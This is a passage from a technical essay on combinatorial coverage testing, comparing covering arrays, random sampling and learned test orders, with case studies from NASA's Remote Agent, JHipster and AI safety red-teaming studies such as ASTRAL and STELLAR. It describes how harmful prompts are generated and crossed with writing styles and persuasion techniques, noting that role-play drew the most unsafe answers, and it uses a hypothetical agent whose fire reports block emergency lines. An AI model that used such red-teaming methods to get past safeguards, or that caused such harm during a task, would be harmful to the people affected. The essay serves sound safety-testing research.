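Developers can measure the coverage of a dataset even if it wasn't designed as a covering array. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, uses two measures that can give very different results. Total coverage is the t-way coverage defined earlier. Simple coverage is the share of axis combinations for which every combination of values appears. In the paper's example, four tests of four two-valued axes contain 19 of the 24 pairs of values, so total coverage is 79 percent. But only two of the six pairs of axes have all four combinations of values, so simple coverage is 33 percent.

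The stricter measure helps find gaps. The same paper examines more than 7,000 spacecraft tests that engineers had written without pairwise coverage in mind. Among 82 settings, 82 percent of the possible pairs were complete. Engineers could then add tests for the missing combinations without starting over.

ATBench could be extended in the same way. If its unsafe trajectories were spread like uniform random draws, they would lack only about five pairs of values, and five more trajectories would be enough to cover them. The actual number of missing pairs may be higher.

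Coverage measurement also shows the limits of changing one property at a time, as Shang and colleagues do with existing trajectories. Software testers use a similar strategy called base choice, in which they start with one ordinary test and change each setting in turn to each of its other values. With two-valued axes, this covers 75 percent of all pairs of values. But in one study of five programs with 128 planted faults, base choice found as many faults as a pairwise array did, with fewer tests.

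Longer axes make base choice much less thorough. On the five-axis grid, it takes 35 tests but covers 146 of the 568 pairs, or 26 percent. A test would combine waste with physical harm only if the starting trajectory already contained one of them.

### NASA's Remote Agent and the limits of pairs

Pairwise testing became popular enough to attract a backlash. In *Pairwise Testing: A Best Practice That Isn't*, Bach and Schroeder (2006) object to the hype around the technique, although Bach describes combinatorial testing in general as one of his favorite things. Researchers have also disagreed about whether such test sets find more faults than random ones, and some comparisons found no significant difference.

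In 1999, Remote Agent became the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1. Its planner had to turn goals into a schedule of actions without a person checking the result. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how engineers reduced billions of possible inputs to 20 parameters and tested every pair of the chosen values. They avoided impossible cases by building separate test sets for three groups of operating rules. They also ran simpler tests that changed one value at a time, which made failures easier to diagnose.

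The table shows how many bugs the single-value tests found, how many more the pairwise tests found, and how many turned up only in other tests or by chance during development.

| Kind of bug | Single values | Added by pairs | Found otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

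The single-value and pairwise tests together found 88 percent of the bugs in the first two rows, but only half of the interface and engine bugs. The pairwise tests added only 25 of the 193 bugs. They helped most where several constraints had to interact, finding 12 of the 33 cases in which the planner failed to produce a plan in time.

One bug that the pairwise tests missed depended on three values: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation images, and how long the spacecraft took to turn toward an asteroid. The engineers found it by luck. They had chosen most test values by intuition or by taking a high, a middle and a low one. A covering array can't make up for that, because it only combines the values it is given. The planner showed no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues concede that they had no objective measure of its reliability.

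Supporters of combinatorial testing reply that testers should go beyond pairs. Their clearest example is the collision-avoidance module, which had twelve inputs and 41 faulty versions. Pairwise tests exposed 53 percent of the faults, and tests of up to five-way combinations exposed all of them. Kuhn and colleagues covered all combinations up to six-way with 17,000 tests, under 4 percent of the module's 460,800 possible input combinations, and generated and ran them in a few minutes. The result is encouraging, but it comes from planted faults in a single module.

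A similar increase in strength is less attractive for agent scenarios. Covering all quadruples already takes a third of the five-axis grid, and each row is a trajectory that a language model must write and someone may have to check. The magazine article describes this need for checking as the oracle problem and points out that a thousand test inputs are of little use if nobody can determine the correct output for each. The researchers solved the problem for the aircraft module with a formal model that computed the correct outputs, but no such model exists for deciding whether an agent's phone calls endangered someone.

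Better axes may help more than higher strength. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing values at which the planner's behavior changes, and writing an equation for the three times involved in the missed bug. For agents, a developer could replace a general "waste" axis with one whose values are the things an agent might waste, such as computing time, money or a shared public service. Pairing a shared public service with physical harm would lead a writer much more directly to the blocked emergency lines.

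### From software faults to language models

The argument in the 2004 paper by Kuhn and colleagues applies only if the inputs have few distinct values and the program's behavior does not depend on complex sequences of events. Where inputs can take many values, testers group those that should have the same effect and test one from each group. Agent scenarios fit neither condition well. A trajectory is a sequence of events, and its safety can depend on their order, such as whether an agent asks for approval before or after deleting a file. The 2010 guide includes a separate kind of array for the order of events, but the five-axis grid has no axis for order.

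Two trajectories in the same cell of the grid, such as two that both show waste causing irreversible physical harm, can also differ in their tools, users, length and wording, and a guard model may detect the danger in one and miss it in the other. The same two settings make the microwave oven fail every time, but a language model can fail with some wordings or in some runs and not in others. The small Qwen model, for example, gave unsafe answers to some prompts only after five safe ones.

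Smith and colleagues dealt with a milder form of this problem. Their planner made some choices at random, so they treated its random seed as another parameter and tested three values. Three runs are unlikely to be enough for a language model. If a guard model misses a danger in 10 percent of the trajectories that fit a row, developers need 29 independent trajectories for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss. At 29 per row, a 140-row array needs 4,060 trajectories but still covers only 140 cells.

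NIST's researchers counted the conditions that trigger a failure, such as a setting or an input. In a test of an agent, the risk source is such a condition, but the axes for failure mode, harm, severity and reversibility describe what happens afterwards. A developer therefore can't use NIST's percentages to decide how many of the axes to combine when testing an agent. An array of possible causes, with axes for the risk source, the available tools, the length of the task and the pressure from the user, would be closer to the original method.

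The analogy works better for guard models, because a guard's input is the finished trajectory, and all five axes describe it. A guard could plausibly fail on a particular pair of properties, such as waste with physical harm. NIST's data on conventional software can't establish whether guard failures rarely depend on more than a few such properties at once. Tests of AI models with crossed prompts, such as ASTRAL and M3-Test, are more direct evidence.

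Training also changes the purpose of the array. One failing test may be enough for a programmer to find and correct a software fault, but one training example of a pair may teach a model very little. A model can also learn from related examples and handle a combination it has never seen, which conventional software does only if a programmer has provided for it. A missing combination may therefore matter less in training than in testing, and covering a pair only once may be less useful.

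A guard model trained on a minimal array can learn a false pattern, because each pair of failure mode and harm appears in only one row, with one severity. If waste and physical harm appear together only in a case of minor injury, the model might learn that waste causes nothing worse. Developers could build ten arrays and shuffle the values in each, so that every pair appears at least ten times, with different values in the other categories. If the shuffling is random, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of the ten rows with waste and physical harm is also catastrophic and irreversible. The chance that at least one of those rows also has an internal failure as its risk source, and so matches the emergency-line cell exactly, is about 10 percent. A developer who already knows about that cell would do better to seed it and write several different trajectories for it.

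## JHipster, where every valid configuration was tested

Comparisons of test strategies usually rely on already reported faults, so a fault that every strategy misses counts against none of them. A fair comparison requires a system whose failures are all known. In *Test them all, is it worth it?*, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) created a complete record of failures by testing all 26,256 configurations of JHipster, a popular program that generates code for web applications. They could then apply each strategy to the stored results and see which failures it missed.

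### From 48 options to 26,256 configurations

A JHipster user answers questions such as which database the application should use and how people should log in. Each answer is an option, and a full set of answers is a configuration, which corresponds to a cell in the five-axis grid. Version 3.6.1 had 48 options. If users could switch each one on or off freely, there would be 2^48 configurations, or about 281 trillion. But most questions allow only one answer, and 15 constraints rule out further combinations. For example, only a monolithic application, which runs as a single program, can offer login through social networks. These rules leave 162,508 valid configurations.

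The team narrowed this set before testing. It left out the Oracle database, which was hard to automate, and applications with only a server or only a client, which it thought few users would want. It also included all three testing frameworks in every application and added the option of using Docker, a packaging tool. This produced 26,256 configurations. The results cover all of them, but the excluded configurations could contain other faults.

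### Six faults behind 9,376 failures

In all, 9,376 configurations (35.7 percent) failed to compile or build. Halin and colleagues call each of these a failure and the underlying mistake in JHipster a fault. One fault can cause thousands of failures. To find the faults, they searched for combinations of options that failed every time they appeared, then compared the results with bug reports from JHipster's users.

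Testing every valid configuration revealed six faults, five involving two options and one involving four. The most common fault occurred when the MariaDB database was combined with the build tool Gradle, and it caused 3,519 failures. The rarest occurred when the MongoDB database was combined with social login, and it caused 128 failures, affecting 0.5 percent of all configurations. The four-option fault affected 1,468 configurations, all monolithic applications with MariaDB and Docker but no search engine. The other three faults together caused 4,019 failures. The remaining 242 failures came from network problems and errors in the testing tools.

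Halin and colleagues did not tell JHipster's community about the faults, to see how quickly it would find them. The developers fixed the MongoDB fault first, a month before the most common one, which had caused 27 times as many failures. A combination's share of the valid configurations can therefore be a poor guide to how often people run into it.

Even this record may miss some faults. The automatic tests ran only 45 percent of the lines of Java code on average and 32 percent of the JavaScript, so a configuration that passed could still have a fault in code that no test reached.

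### Many failures, few faults

The table shows what each strategy would have found. The one-on strategy picks configurations with a single optional feature switched on, and one-off picks those with all but one switched on. Most-on/most-off takes one configuration with as many optional features switched on as possible and one with as few. Dissimilar sampling starts with random configurations and replaces some to make the set as varied as it can. Fractions are averages over repeated runs.

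| Strategy | Configurations | Failures found | Faults found (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JHipster developers' own choice | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Most-on/most-off | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Most-on/most-off, every match | 574 | 190 | 2 |
| One-off | 34 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| One-on | 34 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Every single option (strength 1) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Pairwise (strength 2) | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 14.6 | 4.5 |
| Dissimilar | 41 | 17.6 | 4.7 |
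| Strength 3 | 126 | 52 | 6 |
| Random | 126 | 45.0 | 5.3 |
| Dissimilar | 126 | 49.1 | 4.7 |
| Strength 4 | 374 | 161 | 6 |
| Random | 374 | 133.6 | 5.6 |
| Dissimilar | 374 | 139.2 | 4.6 |
| Everything | 26,256 | 9,376 | 6 |

A developer who chose a sampling strategy by counting failures would choose the wrong one. The 574 configurations with the most or fewest options produced 190 failures, but these came from only two faults. The pairwise sample produced 14 failures and revealed five faults. Comparing failure rates wouldn't help either, because they were almost the same, at 33 and 34 percent. Enlarging the dissimilar sample from 41 to 374 configurations raised the number of failures eightfold without revealing any more faults on average.

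The pairwise sample found about as many failures as a random sample of the same size, but half a fault more on average. Its main advantage is with the rarest fault, because it was certain to include the pair that triggers it, MongoDB with social login. A random sample of 41 configurations has an 18 percent chance of including that pair, and a developer would need about 613 to raise the chance to 95 percent.

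The one fault the pairwise sample missed must be the one involving four options, although it affects 11 times as many configurations as the MongoDB fault. A random sample of 41 configurations would include it 91 percent of the time. Pairwise sampling is therefore good at finding simple combinations even when they are rare, while random sampling is good at finding common ones, regardless of how many options they involve. Neither is reliable for a combination that is both rare and complicated, such as the cell in which an agent's repeated fire reports block emergency lines.

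The strength-3 sample of 126 configurations found all six faults, including one caused by a combination of four options. Strength 3 guarantees coverage only of three-option combinations, but 126 random configurations would include that four-option combination 99.9 percent of the time, so finding the fault took little luck.

Changing one option at a time did worse than random sampling. The one-on strategy needed all 2,340 configurations that fit its rule to find all six faults. The results of most-on/most-off depended heavily on which two configurations the team picked, and the first two that its software returned revealed no faults. Medeiros and colleagues had earlier found this strategy a good compromise on 135 known faults in 24 systems written in C, so how strategies that test few configurations rank seems to depend on the system.

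### How constraints make some options rare

The MongoDB fault is hard to find at random partly because MongoDB is rare. Plazar, Acher and colleagues reused the JHipster data in *Uniform Sampling of SAT Solutions for Configurable Systems* (2019) and found MongoDB in only 1.8 percent of valid configurations, although it is one of four answers to the database question. The share is so small because choosing an SQL database opens up further choices, such as which product to use and how to store frequently used data, and each choice multiplies the number of valid configurations. A developer who first picked one of the four answers at random, then drew a configuration with that answer, would get MongoDB a quarter of the time.

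Correct bans can have the same effect on the five-axis grid. Catastrophes make up 25 percent of its cells, but only 18 percent if developers ban the immediately reversible ones. Uniform draws then produce fewer catastrophes. Drawing the severity first, then a valid cell with that severity, would restore the 25 percent share.

Filtering out invalid combinations afterwards doesn't guarantee an even spread either. When Plazar and colleagues tested QuickSampler, a fast configuration generator, only 11.8 percent of its output for JHipster was valid. In that output, MongoDB appeared more than twice as often as it should have. This happened to make the rarest fault easier to find, but MariaDB, which is involved in the most common fault, appeared slightly too seldom. On some larger systems, an option's frequency was off by as much as 800 percent, and some valid options never appeared at all. An agent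 scenario generator that discards incoherent drafts could be similarly biased in the drafts it keeps.

### What full testing cost

Two graduate students worked full-time for four months to build the test system. The tests then ran on 80 machines for four nights, using 5.2 terabytes of disk space and 4,376 hours of processor time, or about ten minutes per configuration. In the last of several full runs, 2,325 configurations produced the same suspicious communication error, and the team had to run them again.

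Testing the 41 pairwise configurations at ten minutes each would take one machine about seven hours. But most of the human work would remain, because even a small sample needs a system that can build and test any configuration the strategy selects.

JHipster's developers could test only 12 configurations after each change to the code. They chose popular options, using their own knowledge and anonymous data from users, and all 12 passed. They explained to Halin and colleagues that a fault in a popular option can force an emergency release, while one in a rarely used option does not. Choosing by popularity is sensible when the harm depends mainly on how many people use an option, but applied to agent safety scenarios, it would leave out rare, dangerous cells.

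The five-axis grid has about half as many cells as JHipster had configurations, so running one scenario per cell is feasible. Judging the results would be much harder, because a compiler can't detect whether an agent's behavior was dangerous.

### A later comparison on 30 systems

Sampling by combinations seems to do much worse in later work. *Evaluating T-wise testing strategies in a community-wide dataset of configurable software systems* (Ferreira, Vale and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 versions of such strategies, with strengths from 1 to 4, on 30 Java systems and found faults in 16 of the systems. The best version, at strength 4, found an average of 30 percent of each system's known faults, while random sampling found 68 percent.

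The random samples were much larger, though, with up to 250 configurations per system, which for many of the smaller systems meant every valid one. The fault counts also seem to include repeated failures with the same cause. One media player has only 18 tests but 439 recorded faults. If Halin and colleagues had counted this way, their pairwise sample would have found 14 of 9,376 faults, or 0.15 percent, instead of five out of six.

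A more serious challenge to sampling by combinations comes from a program that simulates a cash machine. It has 80 valid configurations and four recorded faults, and none of the 16 versions found any of the faults, even though one strength-4 sample covered 33 of the configurations. A strength-4 sample contains every valid combination of four options, so these failures must either need at least five conditions or occur only some of the time. JHipster had no faults of either kind.

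Ferreira and colleagues also found that all the faults were in 22 of the systems' 2,740 classes, the units that make up a Java program. Options that affected more of the code tended to be involved in more faults. The researchers suggest using this information to decide which combinations to test most thoroughly.

### Why agents are a harder case

Each of the six JHipster faults caused a failure every time its options appeared together, so testing one configuration with those options was enough to find it. If a guard model failed every time waste was combined with physical harm, a pairwise array would certainly expose the problem, while 140 uniform draws from the five-axis grid would have a 63 percent chance of doing so. But a guard can miss a danger in some trajectories and catch it in others, so a pairwise array might not expose the problem.

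Intermittent failures are also harder to explain in language models. Halin and colleagues could dismiss 242 failures as noise after they found no shared combination of options and checked the logs. A language model's failure may be a real danger even if it disappears in the next run. A full library of crossed tests that researchers ran on vision-language models is probably a closer comparison in this respect.

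Counting distinct faults gives every fault equal weight. This is reasonable for JHipster, where all six faults stopped the application from compiling or building, and the developer would notice. For an agent, finding five dangers out of six is a poor result if the missed one is the only one that can kill someone. Like ACTS, the method in *MulTi-Wise Sampling* (2024) can use a higher strength for some options. Developers choose these by marking them as critical, but few would think to mark wasteful execution.

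Halin and colleagues also had formal rules for deciding which configurations were valid. They spent about two weeks working these out from JHipster's code, and they acknowledge that a mistake in them could have produced false failures. But they could check a doubtful rule against the code or by running the program. Developers have no such check for whether waste can cause physical harm and must rely on someone's judgement of what is plausible.

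## ASTRAL and M3-Test, where crossed tests were run on AI models

Two research teams have tested AI models on every combination in a grid, much as Halin and colleagues did with JHipster's configurations. ASTRAL crosses kinds of harm with ways of asking for it, to see whether language models answer dangerous requests. M3-Test crosses damaged images with damaged questions, and researchers can use its complete results to see how any smaller set of tests would have performed. In that comparison, covering arrays did better than random selection but worse than trying the strongest damage first.

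### ASTRAL's 420 kinds of prompt

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to apply crossed tests to the safety of language models. Its grid crosses 14 harm categories (such as terrorism and animal abuse), 6 writing styles (such as slang and role-play) and 5 persuasion techniques (such as citing an authority) to make 420 cells. GPT-3.5 writes prompts for each cell, the model under test answers them, and GPT-3.5 then judges whether each answer is safe.

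The paper names pairwise selection as a way to reduce the number of cells, but the experiment used all 420, with three prompts in each and 1,260 prompts in total. A pairwise array would need at least 14 × 6 = 84 cells. With 84 cells, the same 1,260 prompts would allow 15 per cell.

Three prompts are very few for a model that fails only some of the time. If all three get safe answers, the true share of unsafe answers in that cell could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 15 prompts, the limit falls to 18 percent, but the other 336 cells would then have no prompts.

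A prompt can also fit its combination of categories without asking for anything harmful. One of the published examples, which combines an appeal to authority with the topic of child abuse, asks for ways to discipline a child without physical or emotional abuse. A safe answer to that prompt doesn't show how the model would respond to someone who wanted help abusing a child.

### A comparison that changed several things at once

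For comparison, Ugarte and colleagues drew 1,260 prompts at random from the existing BeaverTails collection, 90 from each harm category. On five of the seven models they tested, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions produced more than twice as many unsafe answers as the BeaverTails prompts. On the other two, the best version produced 31 percent more (Vicuna) and 22 percent more (Llama 3). Developers have long since replaced the models tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

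It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from coverage. Both sets had 90 prompts per harm category. ASTRAL added the styles and persuasion techniques, but its generator also had 20 example prompts per category that had already drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, and one version could search the news for current topics.

ASTRAL's three versions show how much these other features matter. All three targeted the same 420 cells with the same number of prompts. But unsafe answers from Mistral rose from 267 to 368 when the generator was given examples of each style and technique, and unsafe answers from Llama 2 rose from 21 to 54 when the generator could also search the news. The news search added no cells, though the examples may have improved real coverage a little by helping the generator write in each cell's style.

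Role-play was the most effective style, followed by technical language, while no persuasion technique stood out. The persuasion axis therefore made the grid five times as large without an obvious benefit. It may still matter in particular combinations, but Ugarte and colleagues reported results only for one value at a time.

The team later ran ASTRAL on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3-mini (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025, *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*). They used the 3,780 prompts from the three earlier versions of ASTRAL and 6,300 new ones, 15 per cell. They checked by hand every answer the judge had marked unsafe or uncertain, but none it had marked safe, and confirmed 87 unsafe answers out of 10,080. Of the 122 answers the judge had marked unsafe, about a third (43) were acceptable.

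However, 4,491 of the prompts, or 45 percent, produced only an error message about a policy violation. Arrieta and colleagues suspect that a filter stopped these prompts before they reached the model, and they counted them all as safe. That is reasonable for judging OpenAI's whole system, but it is a clear case of masking, because the grid looks full even though the model may never have seen nearly half of the prompts. If OpenAI removed or changed the filter, the results for those prompts would no longer hold, and Arrieta and colleagues recommend rerunning them in that case.

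The 55 unsafe answers to the new prompts fall in at most 13 percent of the cells. Of these answers, 29 concerned controversial political topics and 10 concerned terrorism and organized crime, but the count gives both kinds equal weight. The researchers also note that their judgements depend on culture. They give the example of an answer that defended civilian use of firearms, which people in Spain view more skeptically than people in some other countries do.

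### Few covering arrays for language models

Few researchers have published tests that use covering arrays on language models, and most of those tests vary harmless features of the wording. In 2023, before ASTRAL, Garn, Kampel and Leithner replaced words in yes-or-no questions with synonyms, using a pairwise array to choose the combinations, and gave the reworded questions to T5 and LLaMa. Perko, Nica and Wotawa, in *Using Combinatorial Testing for Prompt Engineering of LLMs in Medicine*, proposed varying medical questions to ChatGPT in a similar way. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024) applies the idea at an earlier stage, to choose which combinations of factors to benchmark when each benchmark takes a lot of human work.

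In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) used the kind of array that covers the order of events to vary the order of answer options. Four options can appear in 24 orders, but six are enough to put any three options in every possible sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo often changed its answer when the order changed. For some questions, it did so in at least half of the six variants.

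The most direct test of coverage for safety, *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It compared four ways of choosing harmful prompts for six language models: ASTRAL, random draws, a method based on 4-way combinations, and an evolutionary search that keeps the prompts that draw the least safe answers and recombines their features. ASTRAL found more failures than both random draws and the 4-way method on only two of the six models, and otherwise the three did about equally well. On average, the evolutionary search produced failures at 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative.

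Methods that found more failures did not always find more kinds of failure, much as with JHipster. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters and measured how many clusters each method reached.

| Model | Evolutionary search | 4-way combinations | Random draws | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 90% | 92% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 88% | 89% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 93% | 78% |
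| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

On the models that were easier to break, the search kept returning to the same weaknesses, while random draws and 4-way combinations found a wider range. The 4-way method had no advantage over random draws on any of these four models. ASTRAL reached the fewest clusters, but it also had fewer features to vary, so the difference may not be due only to how it covers the grid.

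*STELLAR* also handles incoherent cells in an unusual way. When it tests a car's navigation assistant, it removes only the value that doesn't fit. For example, a request for a repair shop loses its type of food but keeps its rating and misspellings. This wastes less than deleting the whole cell, but a bad rule can still leave gaps. One rule removes the price range from places such as hospitals and museums, so no test would ask for a cheap museum.

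None of these studies uses a covering array to test an agent that acts through tools. Measures designed for agents tend to be simpler. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that an agent calls during the tests. This is marginal coverage of a single axis, and one trivial call is enough to count a tool as covered. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) has a language model generate new unsafe tool calls and checks whether rules derived from an existing benchmark cover them. In an email environment, the rules did not cover 56 percent of the cases that GPT-4o-mini generated. This result reveals gaps in the benchmark, but not which combinations the generator never tries.

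### M3-Test's 400 combinations for every question

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They damaged the images in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and the questions in five ways (typing errors, letters replaced by neighbors on the keyboard, characters misread as in a bad scan, changed spacing and punctuation, and changed capitalization). Each kind of damage had four strengths, which gave 20 versions of each image and 20 of each question, or 20 × 20 = 400 combinations.

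Each model also answered the undamaged question and the 40 versions with damage to only the image or only the text. That makes 441 inputs for each of 1,500 questions, and about 2.6 million answers from four models. The edits never change numbers, negations or very short words, and two reviewers agreed that all 300 edited questions they checked kept their meaning.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answers "black" when the image is slightly blurred, and again when the question contains a few scanning errors. When both occur, it answers "brown". A developer who tested the two kinds of damage separately would miss this failure.

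To find such cases, Wan and Wang kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on all 41 inputs without combined damage. They call a question affected if the model fails on at least one of the 400 combinations.

| Model | Questions kept | Combined tests failed | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 0.30% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51% | 29% |
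| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42% | 26% |

A failure rate of half a percent can affect more than a quarter of the questions because each question is tested 400 times. Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 failures fell on 155 of the 540 questions, about seven per affected question. If the failures had been distributed at random, they would have affected about 87 percent of the questions. The average failure rate over all tests does not show this concentration.

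### Discovery and residual failure

Because every combination has a result, Wan and Wang can take any smaller suite, look up which questions it would have passed, and count how many of those fail elsewhere. They use two measures:

discovery = affected questions that the suite exposes ÷ all affected questions

residual failure = affected questions that pass the suite ÷ all questions that pass the suite

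Discovery is useful for comparing test suites, but before a release, developers want to know how much to trust a passing result, and residual failure comes closer to measuring that.

A suite of the 25 combinations with both kinds of damage at full strength exposes 92 of the 155 affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL, so discovery is 59 percent. Of the 540 questions, 448 pass the suite, but 63 of these fail on some other combination, so residual failure is 14 percent, compared with 29 percent without any combined tests. A suite four times as large, with every combination in which the two strengths are equal, reduces residual failure to 8 percent.

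Milder damage can break an answer that the strongest damage leaves intact. The program chooses new places for its edits at each strength, so a stronger version doesn't contain all the errors of a weaker one. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 25 strongest combinations missed some of the affected questions, and more than half of those fail when the image damage is at full strength and the text damage is one step below.

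Even this complete library comes from only one run. When Wan and Wang repeated every failure of the two Qwen models, about 90 percent occurred again. They also repeated an equal number of passing tests on the same questions, and 0.3 percent failed for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6 percent for Qwen3-VL. These rates are similar to the failure rate in the library. A second full run would therefore probably reveal some new failures, possibly including a few on questions that now count as unaffected.

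### Choosing the first 25 tests

With the complete results, Wan and Wang could fairly compare methods for choosing a small number of tests. They allowed each method 25 combined tests per question and measured how much it discovered.

| Order of tests | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draws | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise arrays, average of 64 | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
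| Pairwise arrays, worst to best | 44–60% | 47–64% | 41–61% | 47–67% |
| Strongest damage first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The arrays treat the kind and strength of image damage and the kind and strength of text damage as four separate axes. They need at least 25 rows to cover the 5 × 5 pairs of image and text damage. Every array includes each pair once, whereas 25 random draws reach only about 16 pairs on average. Covering every pair helps because failures tend to depend on which kinds of damage are combined.

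The arrays' lead may come partly from replacement tests. Some edits change nothing, for example when the program finds no suitable word in a short question. For the two Qwen models, about 45 percent of the combinations leave either the image or the question unchanged. Wan and Wang replace such duplicates with the strongest remaining combinations. On average, roughly 11 of an array's 25 tests probably came from the strongest-first order, and an array without replacements might have done worse.

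An array's discovery also depends on luck. All 64 arrays have complete pairwise coverage, but their discovery on Qwen2.5-VL ranges from 41 to 61 percent, and the worst falls below the average for random draws. Each array tests a given pair of damage types at only one of 16 combinations of strength, and the coverage guarantee doesn't determine which one. A developer who builds a single array can't tell in advance how much it will discover.

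The strongest-first order finds more failures than the best of the 64 arrays on every model. Its 25 full-strength combinations include every pair of image damage and text damage, so it keeps the spread that helps the arrays. But it leaves out most pairs that involve weaker damage, so it covers only 46 of the 121 pairs of values, or 38 percent. A suite with much lower coverage can therefore find more failures if it is based on a correct belief about where failures occur.

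The learned order is based on test results instead of that belief. Wan and Wang counted how often each of the 400 combinations had made the other three models fail, then tested the target model on the combinations with the most failures first. They learned the order from one group of images and tested it on another, so both the model and the images were new. Knowing the target model's own past failures would have raised discovery on the Qwen models only from 80 to 81 percent. Different models evidently have similar weaknesses. For example, blur with neighboring-key errors was the worst pair for both Qwen models.

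The learned order's advantage is largest when very few tests are run. For the Qwen models, the first ten tests in the learned order find about 70 percent of the affected questions, compared with about 30 percent in the strongest-first order. After 200 tests, there is little difference. For BLIP-2, the improvement at 25 tests is too small to distinguish from chance, since only 89 questions were affected.

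### What a test history costs

A learned order saves work only if someone has already run the full grid on other models. For Qwen2.5-VL, the costs for 300 new questions were roughly as follows.

| Task | Calls to a model |
|---|---|
| Single-damage tests, then 25 combined tests for each question that passes | 12,400 |
| The same, but with all combined tests | 33,000 |
| Collecting the history of the other three models | 349,000 |

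The middle figure is an estimate based on the number of calls needed to get complete results for 1,200 questions. The learned order saves about 21,000 calls for each batch of 300 questions, so a developer who had to collect the history first would need about 17 batches to save as many calls as the collection used. Running every combination would also find all the failures in the library, while the learned order finds about 80 percent. The method makes most sense for a company that tests successive model versions and has kept its old results.

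Results from an older model can help in choosing which tests to run on a newer one, but they can't replace those tests. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly under all 441 conditions. Qwen3-VL, which is newer and more accurate, answered 78 of those questions (20 percent) incorrectly under at least one condition.

An order learned from past tests ranks combinations by how often they caused failures, so a combination that seldom fails but could kill someone would be tested late. A cell that nobody has tested would have no failure history, so the order would give a developer no reason to try it. Repeated fire reports that block emergency lines would be such a cell if earlier agent tests never included them. Developers could weight past failures by severity, but they would still have to set aside part of the budget for untested cells.

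### How far the results apply to agents

The four models are small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 may fail less often or in different places. The failures are also harmless in themselves, and a wrong answer about an object's color counts as much as any other, so the results can't show which method would find the most serious failures.

M3-Test also avoids incoherent cells. Any blurred photograph can accompany any misspelled question, so nobody has to filter out impossible combinations and risk deleting valid ones. Ordinary programs damage the inputs exactly as specified, whereas a language model writing an agent scenario may produce one that belongs in an easier cell. The comparison therefore tests the choice of cells under almost ideal conditions.

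Agent grids also often lack another convenient feature, values that can be ordered by strength. Testers can guess that heavy blur is harder than light blur, but the 14 failure modes in the five-axis grid have no such order. Severity is ordered, but it describes how bad the result would be, which may be unrelated to how easily a guard model misses the danger. A developer without a reliable guess or a history would have to choose between arrays and random draws, and the arrays did better on average.

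A full grid also covers only the values that someone put on its axes. With three kinds of image damage and three kinds of text damage, M3-Test would have found on average about three fifths of the affected questions for the Qwen models, though this share varied considerably depending on which three the researchers chose.

### RACC and coverage inside the model

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use no labeled axes in *RACC*. They measure how widely a set of harmful prompts spreads within a model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it reads a text. They first feed the model 100 harmful prompts and find the 64 directions in which these numbers vary most, then measure how strongly each test prompt activates each direction.

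One of their six measures is a counterpart to pairwise coverage:

pairwise concept coverage = pairs of directions that some prompt activates together ÷ all pairs of directions

With 64 directions, there are 2,016 pairs. The other measures count single directions, levels of activation, and groups of similar prompts.

Adding harmless prompts to a test set affects the new measures less than older ones. When Wei and colleagues added such prompts to two test sets, measures based on individual neurons rose by 22 and 43 percent, while the average of the six new measures rose by 1 and 3 percent. Adding prompts that had got past a model's safeguards raised the new average by 8 and 18 percent. The new measures also rose when a test set of fixed size included more categories of harm, even though the method did not use the test prompts' category labels.

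This could help where annotators disagree about labels, as they often did for ATBench. But the directions have no names, so a developer can't check whether a dataset combines waste with physical harm. The pairwise measure also depends on the activation threshold the researchers choose. For Qwen 2.5, one of the models tested, the basic test set already covered almost every pair, so the measure couldn't distinguish better sets from worse ones. The experiments used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and single prompts, which are much shorter and less varied than an agent's trajectory.

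The choice of the first 100 prompts matters most for rare dangers. When the test prompts came from categories of harm missing from those 100, the measures for combinations fell by 34 percent on average. Wei and colleagues regard this as a strength because it shows that the method measures the kinds of harm the tester selected. But a test set full of dangers that the first 100 prompts left out can score lower than one full of dangers they included. A developer who wants credit for covering blocked emergency lines might have to include similar cases among those prompts.

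## What a budget of 1,000 trajectories buys under each strategy

A developer with a budget of 1,000 trajectories, the size of ATBench, can choose among random draws, pruning, stratified sampling and covering arrays. Simple probability gives each strategy's chance of reaching a particular rare, dangerous cell on the five-axis grid. Reserving part of the budget for the most serious cells helps a great deal. Pairwise covering arrays do no better than random draws when a danger depends on all five axes.

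### Reaching one cell out of 13,440

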